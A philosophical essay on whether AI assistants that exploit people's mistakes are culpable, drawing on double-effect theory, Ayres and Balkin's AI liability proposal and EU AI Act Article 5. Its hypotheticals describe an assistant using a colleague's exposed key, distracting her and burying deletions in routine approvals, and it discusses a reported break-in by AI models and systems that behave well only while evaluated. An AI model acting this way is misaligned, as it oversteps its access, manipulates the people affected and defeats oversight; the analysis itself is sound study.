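Keeping quiet about an opponent's mistake is part of poker, but an assistant is not in a contest with its user. Suppose a user means to cancel her subscription to the assistant but mistakenly chooses the option that renews it for a year. She depends on the assistant to carry out instructions that she may not be able to check, so Goodin's conditions fit her quite well. Patricia Greenspan holds that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship, and that these terms vary from one relationship to another. Noggle thinks that in any relationship based on trust, respect and a wish to promote the other person's interests, people implicitly agree not to manipulate each other. He was thinking of friends, but an assistant that presents itself as on the user's side invites the same trust. It should therefore tell her about the mistake, and if it notices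 and quietly renews the subscription, it has exploited her.

Dana is a third party, because the assistant was working for her colleague. An agent often has to deal with people whose interests conflict with its user's. If a user sends an agent to buy a second-hand car, the seller has agreed to bargain, and the agent may take advantage of the seller's failure to check what similar cars cost. But if the seller accidentally pastes a bank password into a message, the agent must not use it, because the user would have no right to use it either. A user can't give an agent permission that the user doesn't have. Dana's colleague had no right to use her key, so asking an assistant to use it could not make it acceptable.

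Agents owe third parties less than they owe their users. The car buyer's agent does not have to get the seller a good price, and the assistant working for Dana's colleague does not have to look after her files. Mostly they must not use mistakes that nobody has agreed may be used. Telling Dana about the key would take only one message, so the assistant probably ought to do that too. The hard cases are those where the third party has agreed to bargain but is not fit to do so. If the seller is plainly confused and has begun to agree to anything, the excuse that he chose to bargain is much weaker, and Goodin's duty to protect the vulnerable applies to him even though the agent works for someone else.

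Whether the user also takes advantage of a mistake depends on what they know. Pogge distinguishes profiting passively from actively taking advantage, and thinks the first is generally all right. Dana's colleague profits passively as long as he doesn't know how the assistant finished the job. If he finds out and gives it another job that needs the same key, he is himself taking advantage of Dana.

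### "Malicious" or "exploitative"

People who hold this view can either widen the meaning of "malicious" or use a different word. The wider meaning would cover both the swindler and the assistant that knowingly used Dana's key. It is close to what the trial judge in *Cunningham* meant by "wicked". It is also wider than the legal sense, since it includes an assistant that knew the key was private but had good reason to think that using it would do no damage.

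If "malicious" covered every knowing use of a mistake, it would apply both to the assistant that wanted to finish a task and to the one that wanted Dana harmed. We would then need another word for the difference, which matters for predicting what each assistant will do next. The first will presumably leave Dana alone once the task is done, but the second may not.

"Exploitative" avoids this problem because it describes what the assistant did with Dana's mistake without implying hatred. It also leaves open whether the assistant did wrong. Wood (1995), in *Exploitation*, argues that exploitation is not wrong by definition, although we think it shameful to take advantage of a person's vulnerability and degrading to be taken advantage of. A chess player, for example, can exploit a weak defence without doing anything shameful. Anyone who criticises Dana's assistant as exploitative therefore still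 has to show that it took unfair advantage of her. This makes "exploitative" more useful than "malicious", though it sounds milder, and the woman who lost her life savings might reasonably want a stronger word.

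## The view that conduct should be judged without asking about intent

Under both the ill-will view and the knowing-use view, somebody has to work out what Dana's assistant wanted or knew. That could take a long time, and her employer has to decide tomorrow whether to leave the assistant running. People who would set mental states aside think the employer can decide by comparing what the assistant did with what a reasonable agent would have done in its place. Some philosophers go further and deny that intention ever affects whether an act is permissible, but the practical argument does not depend on that claim.

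### Patterns of harm

When someone does great harm to a community he belongs to, its members often argue about whether he meant to. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, some people thought its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had cynically used a charitable movement to clean up his reputation. Others thought he had sincerely wanted to do good but had gone about it ruthlessly and foolishly.

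The truth about such people may lie somewhere between the two. A person can exploit others while telling himself stories that justify his behaviour, and he may believe most of them. People are quite good at detecting bad intentions, so someone who never puts the plan into words, even in his own head, is harder to catch. A community that guards only against conscious villains will miss him, so it would do better to look for patterns, such as a history of recklessness or a series of people left worse off, and to protect itself whatever the explanation.

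The claim that most exploiters lack explicit malice is based on experience of a few communities, not on a count. But most of us have met one or two such people, and the argument holds even if they are a minority, as long as there are enough of them to make malice a bad test.

The argument is stronger for machines in one respect. Dana can at least imagine what a self-deceiving colleague is thinking, but people disagree about whether the assistant thinks at all. She can change her key without waiting for that disagreement to be resolved.

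### Only doing what it was told

In *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay of July 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander made a related argument about the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. Besides the reduced guardrails, he listed as a mitigating factor that OpenAI might have botched the test environment. He also granted that the AI was in some sense "only doing what it was told", since OpenAI had set it a problem and presumably had not told it to leave other companies alone. "But that's how misalignment was always going to work!" he wrote. (An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals that its makers did not want it to have.)

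Alexander compared the break-in to a thought experiment in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible converts the entire world into paperclips, killing everyone. That AI also does what it was told. He explained the real case by saying that companies now train agents on whether they succeed at tasks, which gives the agents something like a goal of succeeding, and that they will sometimes pursue this goal in ways nobody intended.

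James Lewis wrote that machines have instructions, not intent, and took this as a reason not to call an AI rogue. Alexander drew nearly the opposite conclusion from much the same fact, arguing that if obedient systems can do this sort of thing, then showing that one system was obedient, or bore its victim no grudge, is no reassurance about the next one.

Alexander still considered some mental states. He asked whether the AI "knew" that what it was doing was wrong, and whether a smarter version would have tried to hide what it had done. His argument shows that an absence of malice is poor evidence of safety, but it leaves open whether knowledge matters.

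### Risky agents without intentions

Many legal rules make liability depend on the state of mind of whoever caused the harm. If a program has no state of mind, a company might escape those rules by replacing an employee with a program. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) try to prevent this. They start from the premise that current AI agents do not have intentions as humans do.

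Ayres and Balkin point out that the law already has two ways of judging conduct without finding an actual intention. Sometimes it ascribes one. In American tort law (the law of civil wrongs), a person who acts knowing that a result is substantially certain is treated as having intended it. At other times the law applies an objective standard, as in negligence, which compares the conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. Ayres and Balkin would use both for AI. Courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Where a rule requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness in a human, courts would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and deployed the program had acted reasonably. Where the law already holds humans to a stricter standard, as it does those who manage other people's money, it would apply the same standard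 when a program does the work.

The duties all fall on people and firms. A company is responsible for what its program does on its behalf, as it would be for an employee. It may also be liable for training or supervising the program badly, or for offering the public a program that it should have known might hurt someone. In Dana's case, a court could ask whether a reasonable developer would have made the assistant check whose key it was, and whether her employer should have given it access to the shared folders. The court would not have to establish whether the assistant knew that the key was private, and the answers would be the same whether the assistant wanted to finish a job or to harm Dana. They might be different if the folder had been titled "team logins", because a careful human would have used that key too.

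This is harsher than the law often is with people. Ayres and Balkin explain that courts ask what people had in mind in order to protect their freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that a state cannot convict someone of making threats online unless he had some understanding that his words were threatening. Otherwise, fear of misjudging the line would keep people from saying things they are entitled to say. These reasons don't apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect and doesn't censor itself for fear of a trial.

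However, a developer worried about lawsuits may build an assistant that refuses many reasonable requests. Ayres and Balkin respond that they mostly want reasonable care, not perfection, which should leave room for useful products. How well that works will depend on whether developers can predict what a court will consider reasonable.

Ayres and Balkin's main example is a language model that invents crimes when someone asks it to list a person's offences. They say it would make no sense to ask whether the model lied, or even to compare it with a careless journalist, and they liken it instead to a badly designed product. In their view, its developers should choose training material carefully, filter and test the output, and warn users, though a warning does not excuse a bad design. They still consider the user's intent. If someone writes a prompt in order to get defamatory material about a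 public figure, true or not, and publishes it, they think the law should treat that as actual malice (in American defamation law, knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is).

Some lawyers think the premise that AI lacks intentions is already out of date. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, cite experiments in which autonomous agents persisted in goals and formed their own strategies. They propose a set of factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, without making the AI a legal person. But Ayres and Balkin's remedy could still work if their premise is wrong, because even if Dana's assistant did have intentions, a court might find it easier to examine how the developer built it.

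### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, contains a rule of this general kind. Article 5 lists practices that the Act bans outright, and its first two points deal with manipulation and exploitation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025) explain the Commission's interpretation of these points, which does not bind the courts.

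Point (a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques. The techniques must have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behaviour. They must also appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, so that she makes one she otherwise would not have made. This must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to her or someone else.

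Point (b) covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". It repeats the words about objective or effect and the requirement of significant harm. It does not require proof that the person's ability to make an informed decision was impaired, because the people it protects may have less of that ability to begin with.

The European Commission says that, because of the words "or the effect", an intention to distort behaviour is sufficient for the ban but not necessary. Its example is a company's chatbot that is meant to help people live healthily but pushes some users into exercising without rest or water, until one has a heart attack. If the company could reasonably have expected some users to follow such advice and did nothing to prevent it, the ban applies even though the company never wanted anyone hurt.

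The guidelines interpret "purposefully" as covering techniques that are designed to undermine free choice or "objectively aim" to do so. Although the word seems to require intent, a technique can therefore qualify even if no human intended that effect. A system may learn to manipulate from examples in its training data, or because manipulation received better ratings from human reviewers. The Commission says that the objective may belong to the system itself, which comes close to ascribing an aim to a machine without claiming that it is conscious.

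The rule still does not judge by effects alone. According to the European Commission, it matters whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took proper precautions. A company that took them generally does not break the rule if its system manipulates someone only incidentally or its chatbot occasionally makes things up. Another exception, based on Recital 29 in the Act's explanatory preamble, covers harm from outside factors that the company could neither control nor foresee, such as an unrelated crisis in a user's life. The ban therefore resembles a negligence rule with an added high threshold of harm.

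Under the guidelines, whether harm meets that threshold depends on how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether it can be undone. Serious injury and the destruction of property qualify, and psychological and financial harm can too. Bruises and temporary discomfort are usually too minor.

### Whether the Act covers ordinary carelessness

Point (b) mostly does not cover carelessness. Its list of vulnerabilities is closed, and carelessness is not on it. The European Commission excludes loneliness because anyone may be lonely, and anyone may be careless too. Dana would belong to a protected group if she left her key in the shared folder because of a cognitive disability, but not if she was merely busy. Even with a disability, she might not be protected, because point (b) applies only if the assistant distorts her behaviour, and an assistant that quietly picks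 up a key does not influence what she does.

Point (a) protects everyone, but it has the same limitation. The assistant that distracts Dana with trivial questions is a better candidate. The guidelines list "misdirection" among subliminal techniques, meaning drawing a person's attention to one thing so that she fails to notice another, often by exploiting weaknesses in her attention. The trivial questions fit this description well. It is less clear that failing to notice an exposed key counts as a decision, or that losing some files is significant harm. The loss probably would be significant if the files were irreplaceable and her livelihood depended on them.

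So Article 5 can apply when an AI system induces a mistake and causes serious damage, but it hardly ever applies when the system finds a mistake someone has already made. Other laws that apply alongside the Act, such as those on data protection and consumer rights, may cover those cases. The Commission also wants authorities to read the bans narrowly, because breaking them carries the highest fines in the Act, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

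Point (b) does cover some of the predatory conduct that worried Véliz. The European Commission's example is an algorithm that aims advertisements for predatory loans at people in low-income postcodes who are in dire financial trouble. According to the Commission, a system that disadvantages poor people only because of biased training data does not automatically exploit them, but it does if the company knows that the system unlawfully discriminates against them, knows that serious harm is likely and fails to correct it. The company's knowledge, rather than the machine's, therefore matters here even under a rule that does not require intent.

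### Enforcement and amendment

The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since 2 August 2025. Around the first anniversary, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action under Article 5, and that responsibility for enforcing it was split among many national bodies.

In January 2026 the Commission opened the best-known European case of the period, an investigation into X after sexualised fake images made with its AI tool Grok appeared on the platform. The investigation was opened under the Digital Services Act rather than the AI Act, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission first used its investigatory powers under the AI Act on 29 August 2026. It sent requests for information about model safety,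 copyright and training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. How an authority would apply the words "or the effect" in a contested case still seems to be untested.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds to Article 5 a ban on AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, with effect from 2 December 2026. The ban does not concern carelessness, but it treats intent differently for providers and users. A provider breaks the rule if it intended the system to produce such material, or if that outcome was reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacked adequate safeguards. A user breaks it only by using the system for that purpose, so accidental generation does not count. The law firm William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions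 And Marking Deadline* (2026) adds that a system's capability to produce the material is not enough on its own to break the rule.

Ayres and Balkin recommended roughly this division for defamation. The company that builds the system must meet an objective standard, and purpose matters only for the person using it.

### Bad luck and plans

If conduct is judged only by its effects, the software fault that deleted Dana's files was as bad as the assistant that wanted to harm her. Few people would accept that, if only because the two need different remedies. An engineer can repair the fault, but an assistant that wants to harm Dana may well try again.

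Defenders of the view can answer that they need not judge by effects alone. They can apply an objective standard based on what a reasonable developer would have foreseen and prevented, which is enough to separate bad luck from carelessness but not carelessness from a plan. To separate those, they can look for patterns. One lost set of files shows very little, but bad luck is no longer a good explanation if the assistant keeps using other people's keys after its developer has corrected it, and always when a key would help it finish a task.

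A pattern in a person's conduct may take years and several more victims to appear, but a developer can test software with dummy files, running the same situation hundreds of times and changing one detail at a time, without anyone getting hurt. Such tests can miss bad behaviour, since the European Commission mentions systems that learn to recognise when someone is evaluating them and behave well until the evaluation is over. A catastrophic first offence may also leave nobody alive to look for a pattern.

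The reason for the conduct also affects what to do next. A cycling team once nearly expelled a rider who had accepted a drink from a rival and then tossed the bottle, still half full, into a ditch. The man deciding was so baffled that he talked to the rider first, and it seems the rider had just been very confused about the sport's conventions. Expelling him would have protected the others, but explaining the conventions might protect them just as well with far less harm to him. Similarly, Dana's employer can cut off the assistant's access without knowing why the assistant used the key, but it will probably need to know why to fix the problem.

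### Harmless conduct

A rule that ignores intent can also penalize people who have done nothing wrong. If Dana's employer were strictly liable for whatever its assistant did, it would have to pay even if the assistant had every reason to think the key was for shared use. Communities that watch for patterns of harm run a worse risk, because clumsy or unlucky people can look like predators and their accusers no longer have to prove intent.

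Lawmakers can reduce the risk with exemptions, as they did in Article 5 by requiring significant harm and exempting companies that take proper precautions. But every exemption also permits some harmful conduct. An assistant that quietly renews unwanted subscriptions costs most people little, but a million renewals add up to a lot of money. Article 5 would probably not apply, because the European Commission considers the number of people affected but also requires a significant effect on each of them.

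Mistakes of this sort also matter less when the suspect is a program, because restricting an assistant unnecessarily somewhat inconveniences its users, while expelling or convicting a person unnecessarily is unjust. So it is reasonable to ask about intent before punishing Dana's colleague but to restrict the assistant without asking, at least as long as the restriction doesn't harm the assistant itself.

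A harder problem is that some conduct is difficult to describe without mentioning its purpose. A colleague who needed the answers might send Dana the same trivial questions, so whether they amount to misdirection depends on what they are for. The Commission's phrase "objectively aim" suggests looking at how the assistant behaves, for example at whether the questions stop as soon as Dana has changed her key. That avoids claims about the assistant's inner life, but it is still a way of finding out what the assistant was trying to do. Condemning its use of her key does not require knowing this, since a careful agent would have asked her first.

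## Whether intention changes what is permitted or only what we think of the agent

Some philosophers think an agent's purpose never affects what it may do, although a bad purpose may make us think much worse of the agent. Others think a bad purpose can make an otherwise permissible act wrong. They have argued mostly about bombs, trolleys and poison, but the answer also matters to anyone who thinks that knowingly using a mistake is about as bad as malice. Such a person blames the assistant that knew the key was private more than the one that failed to check. The question is whether the first assistant did a further wrong or only gave us reason to think worse of it.

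### The doctrine of double effect

Most accounts trace the doctrine of double effect to Thomas Aquinas in the thirteenth century. Augustine had held that a private person may not kill even in self-defence. Aquinas answered that one act can have two effects, and the agent may intend only one of them. Someone who strikes an attacker may intend only to save his own life, and the attacker's death is then "beside the intention". The defender still acts unlawfully if he uses more force than he needs.

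The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes a modern version by Joseph Mangan (1949). A person may do something that he foresees will have both a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold:

- The act is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
- He intends the good effect and not the bad one.
- The bad effect is not his means of producing the good one.
- He has a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

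The standard illustration is a pair of bombers, whom McMahan (2009) makes as alike as possible in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*. Each is fighting in a just war and bombs a military facility, and the blast also destroys the children's hospital next door. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the facility and foresees that the children will die. The terror bomber wants the children dead so that the enemy will lose heart and surrender. He targets the facility only because bombing it is the best way to make an explosion large enough to demolish the hospital. Both pilots make the same movements, and in both cases the children die and the war is won.

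Both pilots cause the same deaths and win the same victory, so proportionality cannot distinguish them. The difference is that the terror bomber intends the deaths as his means of winning. If someone had evacuated the hospital the night before, his plan would have failed, whereas the tactical bomber would have been relieved and his plan would still have worked.

In traditional Catholic teaching, the ban on killing innocent people as a means is absolute. A secular defender can hold the weaker view that a reason good enough to justify a harm as a side effect may not justify the same harm as a means.

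Neither version excuses every unintended harm. A doctor cannot justify giving a patient with kidney stones a lethal dose of morphine by saying he intended only to treat the pain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, plausible versions also require people to minimize the harm, and Michael Walzer has argued that they must accept some extra risk or give up some benefit to do so. The doctrine can also permit some intended harms, such as a surgeon amputating a limb to save a patient's life.

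These conditions decide much of Dana's case before anyone asks about intention. Finishing a data job by the evening is not a serious enough reason to overwrite her files, even as a side effect, and the assistant could have avoided it by asking. The doctrine's distinction between intended harm and side effects matters only when more is at stake. Suppose the job would identify patients who had received a contaminated drug, and nobody could reach Dana. Overwriting her files as a side effect might then be justifiable, but a believer in double effect might still hesitate to delete them to make room. Most people would probably allow both, because files matter much less than lives.

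### Closeness

Jonathan Bennett attacked the doctrine of double effect by arguing that the terror bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war ends, as *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) explains. If they miraculously came back to life afterwards, his plan would still have worked. The bomber can therefore claim that he intended only for them to seem dead, and that their real deaths were a side effect.

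Philippa Foot had already seen that such claims could be taken too far. In her example, a fat man leading a party out of a cave gets stuck in its mouth. Water is rising behind him, and the people trapped inside have a stick of dynamite. They might say, "We didn't want to kill him ... only to blow him into small pieces". Foot thought defenders of double effect would rightly reject this, but would have trouble saying where to draw the line.

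Philosophers have made similar claims about pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley. Black (2019), in *Closeness, conscience, and best interests*, quotes Ralph Wedgwood's suggestion that the person pushing intends only a collision. If the man survived, the plan would not require anyone to kill him.

This way of describing a plan would also clear most people who exploit mistakes. The assistant that uses Dana's key does not strictly need her to have made a mistake, because its plan would work just as well if she had left the key there on purpose. The assistant that sends her trivial questions could say that it intended only to keep her busy, not uninformed.

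The traditional answer is that some effects are so close to what an agent intends that he must intend them too. But it has proved hard to say how close is close enough, and a generous standard counts too many effects as intended. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, imagines someone whose only defence against a killer is a flame-thrower at short range. Followers of Aquinas want to say that she may intend only to stop him, while foreseeing that he will die. But if the terror bomber cannot intend that his victims seem dead without intending their deaths, then presumably she cannot intend to stop the killer with a flame-thrower without intending his.

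William FitzPatrick proposed a more exact standard in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*. He distinguished what an intended event causes from what it constitutes. Given what people are made of, blowing a man to pieces constitutes killing him, rather than starting some further process that might then kill him. So nobody can intend to blow a man to pieces and claim not to intend to kill him.

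This standard gives a sensible result in Dana's case. Because she has not agreed, opening her account with her key is the same act as opening it without her permission, and an assistant that knows this cannot call the lack of permission a side effect. Opening the account may also lead to the loss of the files, but only through further steps, so the assistant may truthfully say that it did not intend the loss, though that doesn't excuse it.

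### Quinn's revision

In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Warren Quinn (1989) hoped to avoid the question of closeness by defending a version of double effect based on how an agent's plan involves the victim. Agency is direct, in his terms, when the agent deliberately involves someone in something because her involvement serves his purpose, and she is harmed at least partly as a result. It is indirect when he plans no such involvement for her, or when the involvement he plans does not contribute to the harm. Quinn held that, other things being equal, direct agency needs a stronger justification.

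The harm itself does not have to be useful to the agent. The terror bomber intends his bombs to hit civilians as a way to frighten their government, and this makes him a direct agent whether or not he needs the civilians to stay dead.

Quinn also divided direct agency into two kinds. An opportunistic agent benefits from the victim's presence, as the terror bomber does, since an empty city would be no use to him. An eliminative agent wants to remove an obstacle that the victim presents, as when someone kills an attacker in self-defence. Quinn thought it "would not be surprising" if people found what he called harmful exploitation harder to justify than harmful elimination.

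Quinn explained the difference by what the agent presumes. The tactical bomber presumes that the civilians' lives matter less than his goal, which is already bad. The terror bomber also treats them "as if they were then and there for his purposes". Quinn pointed out that if the civilians had good shelters, the terror bomber would need them to agree to stay outside, whereas the tactical bomber would not care whether they did.

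Steinhoff (2018) rejects this explanation in *Wild Goose Chase*. He replies that if the civilians had anti-aircraft guns, the tactical bomber would need their cooperation too. He also imagines a villain who threatens to kill ten children unless Steinhoff slaps the innocent man beside him. Steinhoff slaps the man and so uses him as a means, but he does not think the man exists for his purposes. He thinks the man has a right not to be slapped, that the ten lives override that right, and that he owes the man an apology.

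The slap example shows that an agent can use someone without contempt. It is a weaker defence of the ordinary exploiter, who has no children to save and does not apologise. McMahan (2018), in *Nonresponsible Killers*, gives Quinn's side a stronger argument that relies less on attitudes. Privately regarding somebody as a tool would be objectionable even if one never acted on it, but McMahan thinks the particular objection is to harming a person by using her without her consent.

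Quinn's definition also includes too much. An official who summons a woman for jury duty involves her in something for a purpose and restricts her liberty in the process. To deal with such cases, Quinn gave direct agency extra weight only where the act would violate a right whatever the intention behind it.

Fischer and colleagues doubt that this is enough. In their example, Jack wants to ask Mary for a date in the library but would feel awkward with Sam there, so he sends Sam away with a made-up story about music at the coffeehouse. A drunk driver kills Sam on the way. Jack has violated Sam's right not to be deceived, deliberately involved him in something for his own ends, and contributed to his death. Yet he is hardly the sort of agent that double effect condemns. Quinn could reply that the harm must come from the aspect of the plan that served Jack's purpose, and Jack only needed Sam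 out of the library, not on the road. But the terror bomber could then say that he only needed the civilians to seem dead, and the problem of closeness would return.

Reibetanz (1998), in *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect*, argues that people can act on the very reasons Quinn finds objectionable when they do some of the things double effect should allow. If those reasons make an act wrong, these acts are wrong too, and the doctrine no longer explains why we permit them.

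### Whether using inattention is using the person

In *Self-Defense*, the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1991) offers a simple test of whether a plan uses someone. She asks whether the agent could still get what he wants if that person miraculously ceased to exist just before he acted. If he could not, he needed the person, and his plan uses them.

If Dana vanished just before the assistant picked up her key, the key would still open the account, so the assistant needs only her past lapse. One could reasonably extend Quinn's principle from people to their belongings and say that the assistant uses Dana's account opportunistically. But that would be just as true if she had been careful and the assistant had guessed the key, so it does not depend on her inattention.

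The assistant's plan would go even better if Dana vanished before it began sending her trivial questions. She is an obstacle because she might notice the key and change it. In Quinn's terms, the distraction is eliminative, which is supposed to be the easier kind to justify. It is a slightly odd example, because the assistant removes the obstacle by using Dana's helpfulness, as Jack used Sam's taste for music.

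Some ways of exploiting inattention also require the person's participation. Suppose the account will not delete anything without Dana's approval. The assistant puts its request to delete her old files among forty routine requests late on a Friday, expecting her to approve them all without reading. The plan depends on Dana giving an approval that she would withhold if she read the list, and that seems as clear a case of using a person as any. The swindler who got a woman to withdraw her own savings used her in the same way.

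So using someone's inattention does not always mean using her, and the difference does not depend on who caused the inattention. If Dana approves everything on Fridays out of habit, the assistant would still be using her, even though it did not cause her inattention.

Thomson did not think that using a person is generally worse than sacrificing one in other ways. She imagines a worker on a subway track with a train coming. He could pull another worker out of the only alcove and take his place, force his way into the alcove and crush the man inside, or push a man in front of the train to stop it. He uses the other man only in the third case, but Thomson thought all three equally bad. Someone who crushes the man in the alcove acts as if he were not there, which shows no more respect than using him.

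Her point is a reason not to treat carelessness as more respectable than exploitation. An assistant that overwrites Dana's files without considering whose they are also acts as if Dana were not there.

### Looking inward

Thomson's main objection to double effect was that it would have people look inward at their intentions to decide whether they may act, which she thought was the wrong place to look. She imagines a pilot whose superiors have ordered him to bomb a town with a munitions factory and a children's hospital. If he asks whether he may, a believer in the doctrine would have to tell him that he may if he would be aiming at the factory, but not if he would be aiming at the children. Thomson called this exchange a "queer performance".

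She then tells the story of Alfred, who wants his dying wife to die sooner. He buys something he thinks is poison and plans to give it to her, but it is in fact the only cure for her illness. Thomson thinks he may certainly give it to her, since she needs it to live, and that his intention makes no difference to whether he may. His intention does make him gravely at fault. People can do wrong without being at fault, and Alfred's case shows that the reverse is also possible.

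If Thomson is right, something other than intention must explain the moral difference between the bombers. She left open what that is, but was attracted to the idea that terror bombing is wrong because it is mostly, or perhaps always, unnecessary for any acceptable purpose. This implies that terror bombing might be permissible if it were ever necessary. McMahan thinks many of Thomson's allies should find that hard to accept. They reject double effect because of common intuitions about examples, yet few intuitions are as common as the one that terrorism is generally wrong and war sometimes is not.

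One could also keep double effect as a doctrine about fault. Thomson said that Elizabeth Anscombe's remarks on intention could be read this way. In *Anscombe, Thomson, and Double Effect*, Cavanaugh instead reads Anscombe as holding that the distinction is crucial for evaluating acts, and treats Thomson's view as a rival to Anscombe's.

McMahan answers the pilot's question by saying that nobody has to decide by introspection. A person who wants to do right usually first asks what she may do and then forms her intention, so when she asks, she has no intention to examine. But the terror bomber already has a plan, so he can sensibly ask whether he may drop the bombs in order to kill children, and the answer is no.

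Alfred's case is harder for McMahan, because as long as Alfred thinks the cure is poison, he has no decent reason to give it. McMahan says that "permissible" has several senses, so Alfred's act may be permissible given the facts and impermissible given what he believes. This seems right, though it narrows the dispute with Thomson, who was plainly talking about what is permissible given the facts.

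McMahan also thinks that even if Alfred's act is wrong, it does not follow that everyone else ought to stop it and let his wife die. He argues that people are responsible mainly for their own intentions, and that preventing harm matters far more than preventing wrongdoing. Given a choice between saving 100 people whom a murderer is about to push off a cliff and 101 who are about to stumble off one, he would save the 101. He also thinks a commander may send a competent terror bomber rather than an incompetent tactical one, although the competent pilot will be acting wrongly.

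Knowing that it meant well would not help an assistant decide whether to use Dana's key. Thomson and McMahan could agree on this, since neither thinks a good intention can make an act permissible when the facts rule it out.

### Permissibility, meaning and blame

T. M. Scanlon once found double effect appealing but came to reject it. In *Intention and Permissibility*, he wrote that nobody had satisfactorily explained why it should matter whether an agent intends a consequence or only foresees it. In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), he tried to explain why the difference nevertheless seems to matter by separating permissibility from meaning and blame.

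Scanlon holds that whether a person may choose an option normally depends on the considerations for and against each option available. He uses an act's "meaning" to refer to the significance that the agent's reasons have for the people involved. To blame someone, on his account, is to judge that the person's attitudes damage the relations others can have with him, and to change one's own relationship with him accordingly. Scanlon thinks people confuse using moral principles to guide a decision with using them to criticise how someone decided. In the terror bomber's case, he thinks we mistake criticism of the bomber's appalling reasoning for a verdict on whether he may drop the bombs.

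This describes Dana's likely reaction to a human colleague well. She might ask him to be more careful if he had failed to check whose key it was, but she would lock her drawer if he had known it was hers. She has lost the same files in either case, but what she learns about how he regards her is different. Whether an assistant's conduct can have this sort of meaning depends on whether the assistant regards her in any way. Scanlon did allow intentions an indirect role because they help predict what an agent will do next, and such predictions are useful even if the agent has no attitudes.

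Scanlon also argued from what people can choose. A woman hates a man who is in danger, but she saves him because his heir, her political rival, would inherit money if he died. Telling her to save him for a better reason doesn't help, since nobody can simply choose what to see as a reason. She can only choose whether to save him, and saving him is clearly permissible.

McMahan answers that believers in double effect forbid acting for wrongful reasons but don't require acting for the best one, and that wanting a rival to have less money isn't wrongful. He also thinks the argument proves too much. Suppose a man could easily save a stranger but would gain nothing by it, and doesn't see her need as a reason to save her. If he can't choose to see it as a reason, then he can't choose to save her, and he seems to do nothing wrong by letting her die. McMahan takes this to refute the argument, since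 we would condemn the man for not thinking harder. This is also a good reply to anyone who thinks an agent's indifference excuses it.

Both sides have relied on a version of the trolley problem called Loop. In the original story, a bystander can turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Loop, the side track rejoins the main line, so the trolley would still reach the five if hitting the one did not stop it. The bystander therefore needs the trolley to hit the man in order to save the five. Thomson thought that an extra bit of track could not make a major moral difference, and Scanlon agreed. If they are right, harming someone as a means can be as permissible as harming him as a side effect.

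McMahan has never shared this intuition. He asks what the bystander should do if, after turning the trolley in Loop, she finds that she could free the man in time. In the original story, she would obviously have to free him. In Loop, the five will die if she does, but McMahan thinks she must still free him, which suggests she should not have sent the trolley at him. Thomson later decided that turning the trolley is wrong even in the original story. The example is weak evidence when careful people disagree this much and change their own minds.

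Frances Kamm argued against the relevance of intention from the victims' side. She said that the people under the bombs have no right that the pilot act only for the right reasons, because his reasons do not affect them. McMahan tests this argument with a case in which an enemy is about to murder a man. You could save the man only by firing a gun whose recoil would break several of your bones, so you may let him die. His organs would save several patients if you shot him first, before the murderer could damage them. He would die at about the same time either way, so shooting him would have no effect on him that he could complain about. Most of Kamm's allies would still say that you may not shoot him. They therefore already believe that a fact about the agent (that he kills rather than lets die) can make an act impermissible without making things worse for the victim. This removes one reason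 for saying that intention could not matter too, though it doesn't prove that it does.

### Tadros and later defences

Victor Tadros objects to using people for a different reason. Steinhoff quotes his view that the objection rests on "a person's right to set her own ends", even if her ends are not the best ones. Someone who harms her by using her makes her serve an end she has not adopted. Tadros allows exceptions if she consents, which makes the end hers, or if she has a duty to serve the end at that cost.

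Steinhoff objects that the tactical bomber's victims also had ends, such as staying alive, and that the dead can't set new ones. If "interfering with her ends" covers anything that frustrates a victim's ends, both bombers do it. If it covers only using the victim, Tadros has repeated that using people is wrong without explaining why.

The difference is easier to see in Dana's case because she survives. The assistant frustrates her ends when it overwrites her files, but when it gets her to approve the deletion without reading, it makes her serve its own end while she believes she is clearing routine requests. As a colleague she may have some duty to help with the data job, but not at the expense of her own files. Tadros's principle therefore explains what is wrong with the Friday list better than it explains the bombers' cases. It is less useful when the assistant merely finds the key, because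 Dana then does nothing to serve the assistant's end.

*Wrongdoing Without Motives*, by Walen, describes Tadros as defining "using" by intention, so that to use another person is to form plans in which she serves as a tool. Walen also defends the principle against using people, but he rejects this reading of it. *Objective Double Effect and the Avoidance of Narcissism* shares his aim of finding a version less concerned with the agent's own moral purity. It focuses on whether a benefit comes at someone's expense.

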